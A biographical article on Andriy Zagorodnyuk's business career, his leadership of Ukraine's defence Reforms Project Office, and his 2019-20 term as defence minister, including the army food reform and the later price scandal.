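# Andriy Zagorodnyuk: career of a Ukrainian defence reformer and former defence minister

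## Business career and the state of Ukraine's army in 2014

Andriy Zagorodnyuk (also spelled Andrii Zahorodniuk; born 5 December 1976) is a Ukrainian businessman who served as the country's defence minister from 29 August 2019 to 4 March 2020. He spent most of his earlier career in the drilling-equipment trade. In 2015 he took charge of the Reforms Project Office, a civilian advisory team at the Ministry of Defence. Since leaving office he has worked on defence from outside government. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Andriy Zagorodnyuk*, he is a nonresident scholar there and chairs the Centre for Defence Strategies, a Kyiv think tank he co-founded.

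Zagorodnyuk's career is unusual mainly because he became defence minister without a military background. When he was appointed, the Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper, wrote that Ukraine had for the first time picked a top defence official from among purely civilian managers rather than from the generals or the political establishment. The condition of the army in 2014 was a major reason that a manufacturer of drilling rigs was considered for the post at all.

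### The army in 2014

In the winter of 2013–14, mass protests in Kyiv, known as the Euromaidan, drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power. Russia seized Crimea, and in the spring war began in the Donbas, an industrial region in eastern Ukraine that includes Donetsk and Luhansk provinces. Russian-backed fighters took over parts of both provinces. The army Ukraine sent against them was short of men, money and equipment.

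Zagorodnyuk described that army in a November 2016 Kyiv Post interview, *Ukraine defense reform leader ‘could write book on how to sabotage change’*. "The army of Ukraine did not plan to be in a war," he said. Its doctrine named no enemies, nobody had prepared for fighting on Ukrainian soil, and the infrastructure was not ready for it.

His most concrete example was medicine. A wounded soldier needs first aid within ten minutes and professional care within an hour. By his figures, nine in ten battlefield deaths occur within that hour, most of them in the first ten minutes if no help arrives. Meeting those limits requires paramedics with the troops, an aid station for each battalion, and field hospitals behind them, and he said Ukraine had had none of these.

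Ukraine suffered its worst single defeat of 2014 in August at Ilovaisk, a city in Donetsk province. Russian soldiers crossed the border and ambushed retreating Ukrainian troops, and Ukraine lost more than 300 men. The parties then signed a first ceasefire agreement in Minsk, the capital of Belarus. It did not hold, and they signed a second in February 2015, during a winter in which Ukraine suffered further losses at Donetsk airport and Debaltseve. Even the defeat at Ilovaisk did not bring quick change in the defence ministry. Zagorodnyuk described Valeriy Heletey, the minister at the time, as resistant to new ideas.

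Civilians did much of what the state could not. Some joined volunteer battalions at the front, and others collected food, clothing and equipment and drove it there. Zagorodnyuk credited them with building a second supply system alongside the official one, and said that both NATO and the Ukrainian government had recognised it as one of the reasons the country survived. He also thought it had upset Russian planning, since Moscow could not have anticipated it. He was one of those volunteers himself, so he was not a neutral judge of their importance. But he also concluded that a country that needs private citizens to feed its soldiers has "almost lost", and that Ukraine now needed a different army.

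### Civilian control and the plan for 2020

Zagorodnyuk traced the army's decay to a lack of civilian control, under which elected and civilian authorities direct the armed forces through a civilian ministry, parliament and public scrutiny. Officers still command troops in battle, but they do not decide alone what the army is for or how it spends its money, and they cannot hide those decisions from civilians. In Ukraine, he told the Kyiv Post, "the civilian population didn't notice that the army had suddenly lost its capabilities."

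He also alleged that the army's collapse was the result of a deliberate plan carried out under Yanukovych. He admitted that he had no documentary proof, but said that the decline had been so persistent that it looked planned, and that many people believed it was. This is weak evidence, because years of small budgets and indifference would have left an army in much the same state. But the argument about civilian control does not depend on the allegation. Yanukovych was an elected civilian and, as president, Supreme Commander-in-Chief, so having a civilian at the top was not enough. If Zagorodnyuk was right, Ukraine lacked the rest of what civilian control requires: a ministry that knew what its forces could do, and a parliament and public that would have objected as those forces declined.

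The ministry was in a poor position to know because its responsibilities overlapped with those of the General Staff, the senior military body that plans for and supports the armed forces. When two bodies share a task, each can leave it to the other, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which one failed to do it. The Kyiv Post called the result of this overlap "Soviet-style chaos" and said it had undermined the forces' effectiveness for decades. In NATO countries, a civilian-led ministry usually makes the strategic decisions and manages the resources, and the most senior officer answers to the minister.

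Ukraine's formal response to the state of its army was the Strategic Defence Bulletin, a 25-page document that President Petro Poroshenko signed in the summer of 2016. It set the goals of defence reform up to 2020. By then, the armed forces were to meet NATO standards, the alliance's shared rules and methods for command, supply, training and medicine. The reform also aimed for civilian, democratic control of the armed forces, which Zagorodnyuk considered its most important aim in the long term.

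Ukrainian officials wrote the Bulletin with substantial help from American, British and other NATO experts. The Kyiv Post reported that no Ukrainian national legislation had come out of such international collaboration before. The drafting was slow and involved several complete rewrites. Zagorodnyuk called it "quite a painful process" but thought it worthwhile because the Bulletin set an agreed direction for the army. Officials who did not want to change anything could no longer say that there was no point in starting because nobody had told them where the army was going.

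Ihor Dolhov, a deputy defence minister, said there were about 600 things to do. Zagorodnyuk said that many of them meant completely reinventing a process, such as battlefield medicine. Four years was a short time for that, and the newspaper treated the 2020 target as debatable from the start.

Expanding the army was easier. In the eighteen months before the interview, the standing army had grown from 150,000 to 250,000 soldiers, and defence spending reached $4 billion in 2016. Russia had 800,000 active personnel and had spent around $65 billion in 2015. Ukraine could not expect to match either figure, which is one reason the quality of its command, supply and medicine mattered so much.

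### Law, finance and drilling rigs

Zagorodnyuk took a law degree at Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv in 1998 and went into finance. *Andrey Sagorodnyuk*, a career timeline on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, lists him as general director of a financial agency, Helvex, from 1998 to 2003. He would have been 21 when he started. He then spent about four years in companies of the Nadra group, first as head of a financial and administrative department, then as chief financial adviser and finally as director of new projects. Nadra makes drilling equipment, and 112.ua names his father as its owner.

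The details of these early posts are uncertain. The profile *Andriy Zagorodnyuk*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where he is a distinguished fellow, begins its account of his business career in 2005, so 112.ua is the only source for the Helvex years. Several company names on 112.ua's list are also garbled in translation.

The firm he is known for is Discovery Drilling Equipment, in Stryi, a town in the Lviv region of western Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian site razomua.media, it has worked out of the town's Metalist plant since 2005 and presents itself as the production division of a London company, Discovery Industrial Services. It made fixed and mobile drilling rigs and their mechanical and electrical components, and it repaired and modernised existing rigs. Such a rig needs a mast and hoist to lower the pipe, a drive to turn it, pumps to circulate fluid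 through the well, and engines and controls for all of these. ExPro's *Andrii Zahorodniuk of Discovery DE has appointed Minister of Defense* (2019), a notice on an energy-trade site, calls the company the only manufacturer of drilling rigs in Ukraine.

Zagorodnyuk later said he had thought he could be useful to the army because of his business experience of "managing change from Soviet standards to international standards". He did not elaborate, but he most likely meant this fairly literally. Soviet industry built to its own state standards, GOST, whereas international oil companies commonly ask for equipment that meets American Petroleum Institute specifications. To switch, a factory has to change its drawings, materials and inspection records, as well as the habits of the people who fill in those records. This could have seemed like good preparation for moving an army from Soviet rules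 to NATO's. But an adviser in a ministry cannot replace managers who will not go along, as the head of a company can, and has no customers whose refusal to buy the old product helps persuade people to change.

Sources disagree on how long he ran the firm. The Atlantic Council lists him as founder and chairman of the board from 2005 to 2019. The Kyiv Post also had him leading the company from 2005, and ExPro still called him its chief executive in August 2019, the day after he became minister. According to other biographies, he was chief executive until 2015, when he went to the Ministry of Defence. 112.ua reported that he became director in 2007, stepped down in 2013 and stayed on as an adviser until 2019, and that the company took the Discovery name only in 2009. From 2018 he also headed a related firm, Discovery Consulting Engineers.

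These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Zagorodnyuk could have given up daily management of the company while still chairing its board, and this would have made sense in 2013, when, according to 112.ua, he started at Oxford. He most probably handed over daily management between 2013 and 2015 and kept a formal tie to the company until he joined the government. If so, he was involved in both business and the reform office for several years, rather than leaving one for the other in 2015.

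It is less clear whether he owned the company. ExPro called him its "manager and owner" in 2019 but gave no shareholding. The Atlantic Council calls him its founder, which does not establish ownership. In 2026, razomua.media reported that the formal owner is a Cypriot company and that the ultimate beneficiary is someone else. ExPro and razomua.media could both be accurate, since shares may have changed hands between the two reports. This evidence supports describing him as the founder and long-time head of the business, but not as its owner.

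In 2013 and 2014 Zagorodnyuk studied at the Saïd Business School in Oxford, which awarded him a postgraduate diploma in financial strategy, with distinction. The Kyiv Post described this as "a finance degree". At least one online biography adds the University of Warwick, but the Atlantic Council and 112.ua both list Kyiv and Oxford without mentioning Warwick, so that claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

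### Stoves, armour and ambulances

Zagorodnyuk told the Kyiv Post that he could have left Ukraine by getting an investor's visa, an American green card or British citizenship, and that he had nearly given up on the country once before. Life had only become harder after the Orange Revolution of 2004, when protests overturned a rigged presidential election, and he and many of his friends were deeply disappointed. The Euromaidan surprised him because the people on the square were just as dissatisfied but were talking about changing the country instead of leaving it.

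When the war began, he sent clothes and food to soldiers at the front. His company, Discovery, then produced armour for military vehicles and heaters for barracks. He also became known for supplying potbelly stoves and for armoured cash-in-transit vans refitted as battlefield ambulances. The vans suited this use because they already had protection that ordinary ambulances lack.

"We heated, probably, 10,000 people," Zagorodnyuk said, and he described the firm as the largest charitable provider of heaters in the war zone. Both claims are his own, and the number is an estimate. If the figure is roughly right, it was a serious contribution for one company. The whole standing army had about 150,000 soldiers in the spring of 2015, so the heaters would have reached the equivalent of one soldier in fifteen.

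He nonetheless dismissed it as "just filling in some gaps" and said it "didn't make much sense from a long-term perspective". His own example of battlefield medicine suggests why. An armoured van can carry a wounded man away from the shooting, but he may still die if there is no trained medic in the back and no aid station to take him to, and donors cannot supply medics and aid stations the way they supply vans.

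Heating and clothing had a similar problem. Anastasiya Lukashevych, who worked for an organisation that partnered with Zagorodnyuk's reform office, told the Kyiv Post that the problem was sometimes the supply system rather than a shortage of goods. The system was confusing, and people in it did not know what they had. Donated stoves would keep soldiers warm for a winter, but the army would still not know how many stoves it already owned or where they were. A volunteer who understood this could keep buying stoves every autumn or try to fix the supply system.

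At the beginning of 2015, some volunteers who had gone to work inside the Ministry of Defence suggested that Zagorodnyuk join them and help reform the armed forces. He agreed because he thought his experience of managing change might be useful. He said the following year that he had not expected the work to keep him there so long.

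## The Reforms Project Office, 2015 to 2018

Volunteers had been working in the Ministry of Defence for several months before Zagorodnyuk joined them. David Arakhamia, who owned an IT company in Mykolaiv, had raised money for soldiers' clothing and found that the clothes often ended up in city markets. In October 2014 he took a group of volunteers into the ministry to change how it bought and distributed supplies. The Kyiv Post reported a year later that this project had closed and some of its members had moved to the new Reforms Project Office, which Britain and other foreign donors sponsored. Zagorodnyuk ran that office, and some of the work it became known for had started with Arakhamia's group.

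Sources disagree on when the office began. According to the Kyiv Post, Zagorodnyuk led it from March 2015 and it officially launched that September. *Towards New Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2016), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, dates the start of work to April 2015 and the minister's order creating the office to August. Most likely he began informally in the spring, before the order was issued. Biographies differ on whether he left in 2017 or 2018, but 2017 is probably too early. He was still in charge when Yurii Butusov of the news site Censor.NET interviewed him for *The Ministry of Defence Reform Office's main projects*. The interview must have taken place in early 2018, because Zagorodnyuk gave results for 2017 and then plans for "this year".

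### How the office worked

The office advised the ministry but was not part of it or of the General Staff. Zagorodnyuk saw this as an advantage because departments had to follow their own regulations and could not freely approach other parts of the ministry or other state bodies, while his staff could talk to anyone at any level. Departments came to the office with problems that extended beyond their own remit.

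The trade-off for this freedom was that the office could not give orders. It could run a trial or draft a regulation, but someone with authority then had to sign it, usually Stepan Poltorak, the general who had succeeded Heletey as minister, and sometimes the Cabinet. Tetyana Rychkova, a volunteer who had joined the office, complained in the Kyiv Post's *Meet the woman campaigning for Ukrainian army in Defense Ministry* that many ministry decisions also needed parliament's support. Some ministry staff had resented the civilians at first, believing that only military people could understand what soldiers needed.

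By early 2018 Zagorodnyuk's small team had 18 permanent civilian specialists, along with volunteers and experts on short contracts, some of them paid by partner organisations. The number of foreign advisers grew much faster, from three in mid-2015 to 29 at the end of 2016 and almost 70 in early 2018. They worked with the ministry and the General Staff, and the office acted as an intermediary. They found it easier to explain an idea first to Zagorodnyuk's staff, who then tried to get the ministry to adopt it.

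From 2016 the office also had more formal ways of reaching the leadership. The minister chaired a new Reform Committee, which had to turn the goals of the Strategic Defence Bulletin into detailed proposals and included 16 people from the office. Poltorak also set up the Defence Reform Advisory Board, a group of senior foreigners who could advise him directly. Its members were John Abizaid, a retired American general who had led US Central Command; Nick Parker, a former commander of British land forces; Jonas Andriuskevicius, Lithuania's first commander-in-chief; and Jill Sinclair, a former senior official in Canada's defence department. Phil Jones, the British special defence adviser in Kyiv, dated the board to August 2016, while the Kyiv Post put its creation in November. The dates may differ because, according to the ministry's overview, the advisers made several study visits during the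 year but began their practical work in November. Zagorodnyuk could not give the ministry instructions and hoped the advisers would help persuade it.

### The food reform

The office made the most progress on its food project. Under the old system, the ministry's procurement department held a central tender for catering, and the cheapest bid won. The winning company handled all the catering, and the military unit only rented out its kitchen and canteen. The food norms dated from the 1960s, and the list had about 30 products.

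Zagorodnyuk said the old catering system "guaranteed bad food" because of its incentives. A caterer that offered anything better than the legal minimum would cost more and lose the tender, so every serious bidder aimed for the minimum. Bidding pushed the price down, but the winner still took its profit and about 40 per cent of the price went on rent and other overheads, which left only the remainder for the soldiers' food. A commander with a complaint had almost no remedy short of going to the minister.

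The office began work on this in March 2015 and tested a replacement that autumn at the Western Naval Base in Odesa and the National Ground Forces Academy in Lviv. Arakhamia's volunteers played a large part in the early trials. They brought in Italian kitchen equipment, took technical advice from two Ukrainian restaurant chains, and bought food from several firms for what the previous contractors had charged. Zagorodnyuk reported that over 90 per cent of those eating the new food were satisfied, but he did not explain how satisfaction was measured. The ministry reported the same result but dated the pilot to October 2016. The pilot must have started earlier, because the Kyiv Post described it in 2015.

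In March 2016 Rychkova still hoped to bring at least ten bases into the scheme that year, but the project was frozen for the first half of 2016. The office had to fight to restart it and to get Cabinet resolutions changed. In the second half of the year the ministry let the office write a plan for the whole army, and approved it in early 2017. Twenty-three units switched in 2017, and the office planned to add 53 more in 2018. That would have brought the reform to 60,000 or 70,000 people, about half of those the ministry fed. Almost all combat units were to switch by the end of 2018.

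Units that joined began choosing their food from a catalogue of 398 products, with more detailed quality requirements than before. They ordered the food themselves and checked what arrived, so the ministry knew whom to hold responsible. New contracts let them demand fines from a bad supplier or end the agreement. Their food managers used a program to plan menus, place orders and record stock. Anyone checking the program could see how much food should be in the store, which mattered because kitchens run by the army's own cooks offer many chances to steal.

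The ministry bought the food through open bidding on ProZorro, Ukraine's public electronic procurement system. Seven lots cost between UAH 67.68 and UAH 81.30 per soldier, evidently per day, and averaged UAH 76. Zagorodnyuk said this was no more than before, but that the money now paid only for food and delivery. His comparison leaves out the ministry's spending on kitchens, which in 2017 included about UAH 100 million for renovation and UAH 70 million for equipment.

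He acknowledged that officials were still doing quality control by hand, which he said would be impossible with dozens of units, let alone hundreds. A specialist was still designing a proper system.

### The 2023 price scandal

The catalogue was still in use when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and in January 2023 it became part of a national scandal. The journalist Yurii Nikolov reported that the ministry was paying UAH 17 for an egg that cost about UAH 7 in Kyiv's shops. NAKO, an anti-corruption committee for the defence sector set up with Transparency International, showed in *The Egg Scandal* that this was a misreading of the contract, which gave UAH 17 as the price of a kilogram of eggs. That price was also a mistake, and the ministry said it should have been UAH 170.

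State auditors nevertheless found that the ministry had paid about 30 per cent above market prices for the foods that units used most, as Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Ukraine's Audit Office confirms food procurement fraud went on in Defence Ministry* (2023). The auditors also found that almost 75 per cent of the catalogue's 409 items had no practical use in army kitchens but still affected the price of the daily food kit.

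Suppliers could exploit this, according to NABU, Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, because the ministry set the price of a kit from the average price of everything in the catalogue, including items nobody ordered. As a simplified example, suppose a catalogue lists only potatoes at UAH 10 a kilogram and cherries at UAH 100, for an average of UAH 55. If the supplier raises potatoes to UAH 20 and cuts cherries to UAH 90, the average stays the same, but a unit that orders only potatoes in winter pays double. Since each soldier's food had to fit within a fixed daily sum, higher potato prices also left less money for other food. NABU alleges that two companies with the same owner made over UAH 733 million in excess profit this way between August and December 2022. It has named suspects but reported no convictions.

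The scandal exposed a weakness in the office's reform. The long catalogue gave cooks more choice, but it also contained hundreds of little-used items in which suppliers could hide a price increase. Oleksii Reznikov, the minister in 2023, told a parliamentary committee that he had inherited the rules from 2016, when the office was drafting its plan. He also said that the system depended on the honesty of each unit's food officer, who could collude with the supplier's local representative (Verkhovna Rada transcript, *Стенограма заслуховування інформації Міністра оборони щодо закупівель харчування для військових*, 2023). It is not clear whether Zagorodnyuk's team or ministry officials chose to price the kit by averaging. In his 2018 interview, Zagorodnyuk named theft and poor quality control as risks, but did not mention this weakness.

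He cannot reasonably take all the blame, though, because secrecy and weak competition probably cost more than the catalogue did. According to Reznikov, a single company supplied the whole army through 2021, so the competition the reform relied on had disappeared. During the invasion the ministry bought food through closed contracts, and the auditors found that it had not monitored food prices at all, but had simply adjusted the previous year's kit price for inflation. After parliament moved these purchases back to ProZorro, the annual bill was UAH 8.19 billion lower than the ministry had expected before Nikolov's article. Venhlinskyi (2025), in *Food Supply of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, put the average daily ration at about UAH 113 in the first half of 2024, down from UAH 120 in 2022, with a catalogue still in use.

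Open bidding did not fix the problem with unit-level ordering. In *How to feed army with basil* (2024), Tetiana Nikolaienko described units that ordered 50 kilograms of basil and 496 kilograms of sago, though no one had ordered either the year before. She suspected that some food officers were trying to discredit new suppliers. She also reported that many units had sent in their orders late in 2023, after which the ministry could not penalise suppliers for late or incorrect deliveries. The contract penalties that Zagorodnyuk had counted on did little to help in such cases.

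Reznikov wanted to replace free choice from the catalogue with 52 set menus, and Nikolaienko favoured the same approach. The ministry is now moving that way. *Military Catering Reform* (ArmyInform, 2026) describes a plan under which units will eventually order complete meals and software will work out the ingredients. The ministry will also buy food separately from its delivery and inspect it before it leaves the distribution centre. Units would keep some choice but could no longer order individual ingredients such as basil.

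### Medicine, sergeants, purchasing and housing

The office's share of the work varied considerably across its other projects. In December 2017 the ministry merged its own military medical body with the General Staff's. A few months earlier, NAKO (2017) had reported that the General Staff's body ran medical care for troops in the field, while the ministry's ran hospitals and medical supply. Zagorodnyuk said neither body had taken on some tasks because nobody wanted them. He called the merger "a real revolution", and even colleagues of his had doubted it could happen. It is reasonable to give the office some credit, since military medicine was one of its listed projects, but only the ministry's leadership could have forced two strong departments to merge.

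A tactical medicine training centre, which the office had also supported, opened in May 2017 and taught to American and Canadian standards. It began to fill the gap in battlefield care that Zagorodnyuk had complained of the year before. But NAKO found the medical supply system "largely unchanged", and people it interviewed said that moving purchasing to local level had not prevented corruption as much as they had hoped. The move had also made oversight harder. These findings were relevant to any plan to let hundreds of units order their own food.

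The General Staff ran the sergeants' programme, which predated the office, and Lithuania took the lead among foreign partners. Zagorodnyuk's staff worked with them on pay and housing law. He said the lack of proper status had driven many professional sergeants out of the army. A new pay scale, due to take effect on 1 March 2018, let sergeants' salaries overlap with officers', as they do in NATO armies, and parliament extended rent compensation to all soldiers serving under contract.

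Jones credited the office with leading the ministry's adoption of ProZorro for procurement. Arakhamia's volunteers had pushed for it earlier, and the reported saving of UAH 200 million in 2015 came largely from their period. The Kyiv Post later reported that the first ration auction saved at least UAH 1 million. None of these reports gave the price against which savings were measured, so the figures are best taken as rough claims. ProZorro covered ordinary supplies and services, while arms purchases stayed largely secret. The office was more involved in agreements with NATO's procurement agency, which gave Ukraine access to foreign suppliers and a way to check whether its own prices were reasonable. In early 2018, the ministry had not yet made any regular purchases through the agency.

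The housing reform went worst. About 42,000 people were waiting for permanent homes from the army, and Zagorodnyuk said some had paid bribes worth almost 80 per cent of a flat's value to get one. The records were on paper and scattered around the department, so an official could move a name up the list without anyone noticing. The British Embassy paid for a team of seven under Glen Grant, a foreign adviser who had helped bring Zagorodnyuk into the office. They worked for a year from summer 2016 and proposed two replacements for the queue. One would set aside a percentage of each soldier's pay as savings for when he left the army, and the other would give him a cheap state loan and later write off part of it. They also wrote new building contracts, because the existing ones gave officials so much discretion that no serious builder would sign. After the embassy's contract ended, the ministry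 had the documents and was considering the queue proposals. When Butusov asked which changes it had adopted, Zagorodnyuk said only that he would have liked there to be more.

### How officials blocked change

Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO initiates formation of working groups for bringing Ukraine's army in line* describes Zagorodnyuk's plans at the end of 2015 for more electronic procurement, automatic control systems across the ministry and a wider food experiment in the coming year. In November 2016 he told the Kyiv Post that most of the pilot projects, which covered procurement, IT, logistics and medicine, had stopped that year, although most had already been working. Several of his staff had quit, and for a time the office did not talk to the press because it had nothing good to report.

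He blamed "a huge backfire from the system", which he called bureaucratic and probably corrupt. Hardly anyone opposed him openly, but officials came up with "a million different excuses". Because the office had no power to investigate, he could not establish who had stopped a project or why. His explanation is plausible and consistent with the food freeze. But he named no officials, and some delays may have had ordinary causes, such as a rule that did need changing or a trial that would have been expensive to extend. His staff could start projects quickly because they worked outside the ministry's structure, but this also allowed unwilling departments to stall by waiting.

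Some work resumed later that November, when the General Staff and American officials launched a programme to automate the armed forces' records, using the software from the office's supply and medical pilots. Zagorodnyuk expected "massive improvements" within months, and he was proved partly right when the food plan was approved early in 2017.

Outside observers were more reserved. In its May 2017 study of foreign military aid, NAKO (2017) found that Ukraine had made significant progress since 2014 in tracking the equipment it received. But it also found that reform at the political and strategic level "remains slow and incomplete", and that excessive secrecy was hindering it. The office's record looks similar. It did best where it could test a change at a single base and count the results, and had much less effect on how the ministry made decisions.

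### The concept for civilian control

Zagorodnyuk's office tried to deal with that larger problem too. With help from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, it wrote a draft concept for democratic control of the armed forces and presented it on 31 October 2016. In the ministry's *Overview of Reforms in Defense Sector of Ukraine* (2016), he said that the ministry already employed many civilians, but none held a senior post or took part in strategic decisions. He said it needed a civilian minister, with civilian deputies and heads of department.

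Few officers understood the idea. He once lectured on it to about 150 people, noticed that they were looking at him strangely, and asked who understood it. One or two raised their hands.

As he described it in 2018, the concept had five main proposals. Officials would hold regular meetings with activists, journalists and volunteers, and would follow new rules on releasing information. A single centre would handle complaints. Civil society groups would win seats on the ministry's public council through open online voting. A civilian "army lawyer" would defend soldiers' rights until parliament created a commissioner to do so.

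These proposals were sensible, but they mostly strengthened public scrutiny, which Zagorodnyuk considered the most developed part of civilian control in Ukraine. He thought parliamentary oversight and a civilian ministry were only beginning. The office was advisory and had no power to appoint a minister.

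## Defence minister, August 2019 to March 2020

Volodymyr Zelensky, a former comedian with no political experience, beat Poroshenko in the spring 2019 presidential election. In July, Zagorodnyuk became a non-staff adviser to the new president and joined the five-member supervisory board of Ukroboronprom, the state group of arms manufacturers. He could now recommend changes and oversee managers, but he had no executive authority.

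Ukroboronprom had been an issue in the election. According to Reuters' *Ukraine president appoints former minister Abromavicius to defence job* (2019), a corruption investigation by local journalists had brought it under scrutiny. Oleh Hladkovsky, a leading defence policymaker under Poroshenko, lost his job early in 2019 after accusations that he had protected large-scale embezzlement in arms purchasing. In June, Zelensky put Aivaras Abromavicius on Ukroboronprom's board. Abromavicius had quit as economy minister in 2016, complaining that vested interests were blocking his reforms. Zagorodnyuk had less than two months there before he moved to the ministry, too little time to change much.

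Parliament appointed Zagorodnyuk defence minister with 314 votes on 29 August, its first day of sitting, the Ukrainian broadcaster Hromadske reported in *Ukrainian Parliament Elects New Leaders*. The prime minister proposes most of the cabinet, but the president nominates the defence minister. Many had expected Zelensky to choose Ivan Aparshyn, a retired colonel who had spent years in the ministry. Zagorodnyuk was 42, younger than any previous defence minister. The Kyiv Post wrote that the new ministry had "no excuse for failure", since Zelensky's party had a majority of its own in parliament.

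### A civilian at the ministry

Zagorodnyuk seems to have been the first Ukrainian defence minister to come from business management rather than from the army or politics. Press reports often called him the country's first civilian defence minister, but Valeriy Shmarov (1994 to 1996), Yuriy Yekhanurov (2007 to 2009) and Dmytro Salamatin (2012) also came from outside the armed forces, all with political backgrounds. Shmarov had been a deputy prime minister, as the defence analyst Serhiy Zgurets recalled in Espreso's *Former defense chief prioritized foreign policy over his agency* (2025). Yekhanurov had been prime minister, and Salamatin belonged to Yanukovych's Party of Regions.

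He was also the first new minister under the National Security Law, which parliament adopted in June 2018. It passed with 248 votes, 22 more than needed, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Rada Adopts Law On National Security*. Ukrinform's *Parliament passes presidential bill on national security at first reading* reported that the bill required the minister and his deputies to be civilians. Otherwise, a serving officer could supervise his own institution.

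The rule was easy to satisfy because an officer became a civilian as soon as he retired. Poltorak had left military service in October 2018 and stayed on as minister. A later bill would make former military personnel wait five years before taking the ministry's top posts, according to the Parliamentary Centre's *Briefing Note on Draft Law No.4210* (2025). It would also let the minister approve the General Staff's regulations, a power that still belonged to the president in 2025. Zagorodnyuk therefore depended on Zelensky for anything involving the top command, though he had more authority as minister than he'd had in the reform office.

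When Zelensky introduced him to the ministry's staff on 30 August, Zagorodnyuk said that the ministry would not compete with the General Staff in military expertise. He described it as "a political representative of the Supreme Commander" that would check whether the forces carried out plans and orders. According to the President of Ukraine's *President introduced new Minister of Defense Andriy Zahorodniuk* (2019), his three priorities were service members, NATO standards and the fight against corruption. Zelensky asked him in particular to improve living conditions for soldiers and their families.

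### Splitting the top command

When Zagorodnyuk took office, one general was both Chief of the General Staff and Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces, so he planned operations, ran the staff that supported the troops and commanded them. The 2018 law divided the job between a Commander-in-Chief, who would lead the forces, and a Chief of the General Staff, who would work under him on planning and support. A Joint Forces Command would direct troops in battle, while the commands of the army, navy and other services would train and equip them.

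In early September 2019 Ihor Kolesnyk, the first deputy chief of the General Staff, promised that the posts of Commander-in-Chief and Chief of the General Staff would be separate by the end of the year, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported. They were still combined at the end of the year because parliament had yet to bring that part of the law into force. Parliament passed a presidential bill to do so on 4 March 2020, the day Zagorodnyuk lost his post. On 27 March Zelensky released General Ruslan Khomchak from the combined post and made him Commander-in-Chief, according to UNIAN's *New appointments made in Ukraine's Armed Forces*. Khomchak's first deputy, Serhiy Korniychuk, became Chief of the General Staff.

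A blog post from the Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre on the region, interpreted the vote as an attempt to weaken the heads of the security services. That might explain the timing, but the law had called for the split almost two years earlier. Zagorodnyuk was in office during the preparations and supported the change, though the final step depended on the president and parliament.

Under the new arrangement the defence minister proposed a Commander-in-Chief and the president appointed him. He reported to both, so a general who disagreed with the minister could appeal to the president. The division of power remained contentious. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov lost the defence ministry after a power struggle with the Commander-in-Chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as Olena Tregub described in *Civilian control over the armed forces is crucial for Ukraine’s future* (2026).

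### NATO's staff structure

Zagorodnyuk also had to finish reorganising the military's headquarters. NATO's joint staffs divide their work into nine numbered parts, with J standing for "joint":

| Part | Work |
|---|---|
| J-1 | Personnel |
| J-2 | Intelligence |
| J-3 | Operations |
| J-4 | Logistics |
| J-5 | Planning |
| J-6 | Communications |
| J-7 | Training |
| J-8 | Resource management |
| J-9 | Civil-military affairs |

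Because every headquarters uses the same numbers for its staff sections, a Ukrainian logistics officer can find his counterpart in an allied staff without first learning how that staff works. The ministry also hoped that giving each task to only one part of the structure would reduce paperwork and overlap between headquarters.

Some of this work was done before Zagorodnyuk took office. The General Staff completed its change in the first quarter of 2020, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *White Book 2019-2020* (2021). He left almost four weeks before the quarter ended, and on 11 March his successor still described the transition as under way. The General Staff's reorganisation therefore seems to have taken place largely during his term. The service commands adopted equivalent structures later in 2020, but combat units were still changing over at the end of the year.

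His broader aim was to meet NATO's military criteria and make Ukraine an Enhanced Opportunities Partner, a status the alliance gives to its closest non-members. In the Interfax interview *Ukrainian defense minister says achieving military criteria for NATO membership*, he called this his main task and said he was "not interested in political slogans". In February 2020 he thought NATO might grant the status in October. It did so on 12 June, three months after his dismissal.

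In January he had said the 2020 defence reform was on track to finish on time. The ministry eventually carried out 87 per cent of the plan for implementing the Strategic Defence Bulletin, by its own count. His successor was more cautious from the start, telling ministry staff that full adaptation to NATO standards was "unattainable in the near future", as UNIAN's *Defense minister stresses importance of Ukraine army's widest interaction with NATO* reported.

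### Ranks and sergeants

Parliament acted fastest on military ranks. According to Ukrainian Military Pages' *Rada approved ranks of the Ukrainian Army in NATO-style* (2019), the previous parliament had ignored several bills on the subject since 2017, but the new one passed a bill on 17 October 2019, seven weeks after Zagorodnyuk's appointment. The bill replaced seven ranks for soldiers, sergeants and warrant officers with eleven, eight of them for sergeants. It also required soldiers to address a civilian minister, who has no rank, by job title preceded by the Ukrainian word for "Mr" or "Ms", according to UNIAN's *Ukraine's parliament passes bill on new military ranks*.

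The extra ranks gave sergeants their own career path. In a Soviet-style army, officers handle much of the daily running of a unit, and an ambitious sergeant has little to aim for unless he becomes an officer. Under the American model that Ukraine was copying, officers make the decisions, while sergeants look after the soldiers and make sure they carry out those decisions.

The new ranks came into use only after Zagorodnyuk had left office. Parliament passed a further law on them in June 2020, and the armed forces began the changeover on 1 October. By the end of that year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, every commander from platoon level to the Commander-in-Chief had a chief sergeant. The ministry said the tasks for creating a professional sergeant corps were complete, but that existing sergeants still had to be re-certified. Zagorodnyuk can take some credit for the 2019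 vote, although the General Staff's programme for sergeants had begun years earlier and Zelensky's majority made the vote much easier to win.

### Arms purchases and secrecy

Zagorodnyuk gave his fullest account of his plans in an interview with the Kyiv Post on 30 January 2020, which listed 11 improvements. The most ambitious was the reform of arms procurement. He said that a few officials had drawn up the annual state defence order in secret, and that the minister had signed it at the last moment, unable to read it all and get answers. Suppliers with the right contacts could profit because hardly anyone outside the group knew what the state was buying or at what price.

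Zagorodnyuk wanted defence planning to begin with strategy. Earlier governments had written doctrines with no connection to the budgets of the next year or two. Under his system, the ministry would first decide which forces it needed, then plan purchases over three years and have to justify each one by the strategy. The ministry had a naval plan running to 2035 and was preparing one for the air force. He also proposed territorial defence on the Estonian model, because he thought Ukraine should not build a smaller copy of Russia's army.

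A new task force, independent of the officials who compiled the orders, would check every purchase. The ministry would publish more of its plans and use fewer non-competitive contracts. Zagorodnyuk accepted that the most sensitive information had to stay secret, but saw no sense in hiding routine purchases such as armoured personnel carriers.

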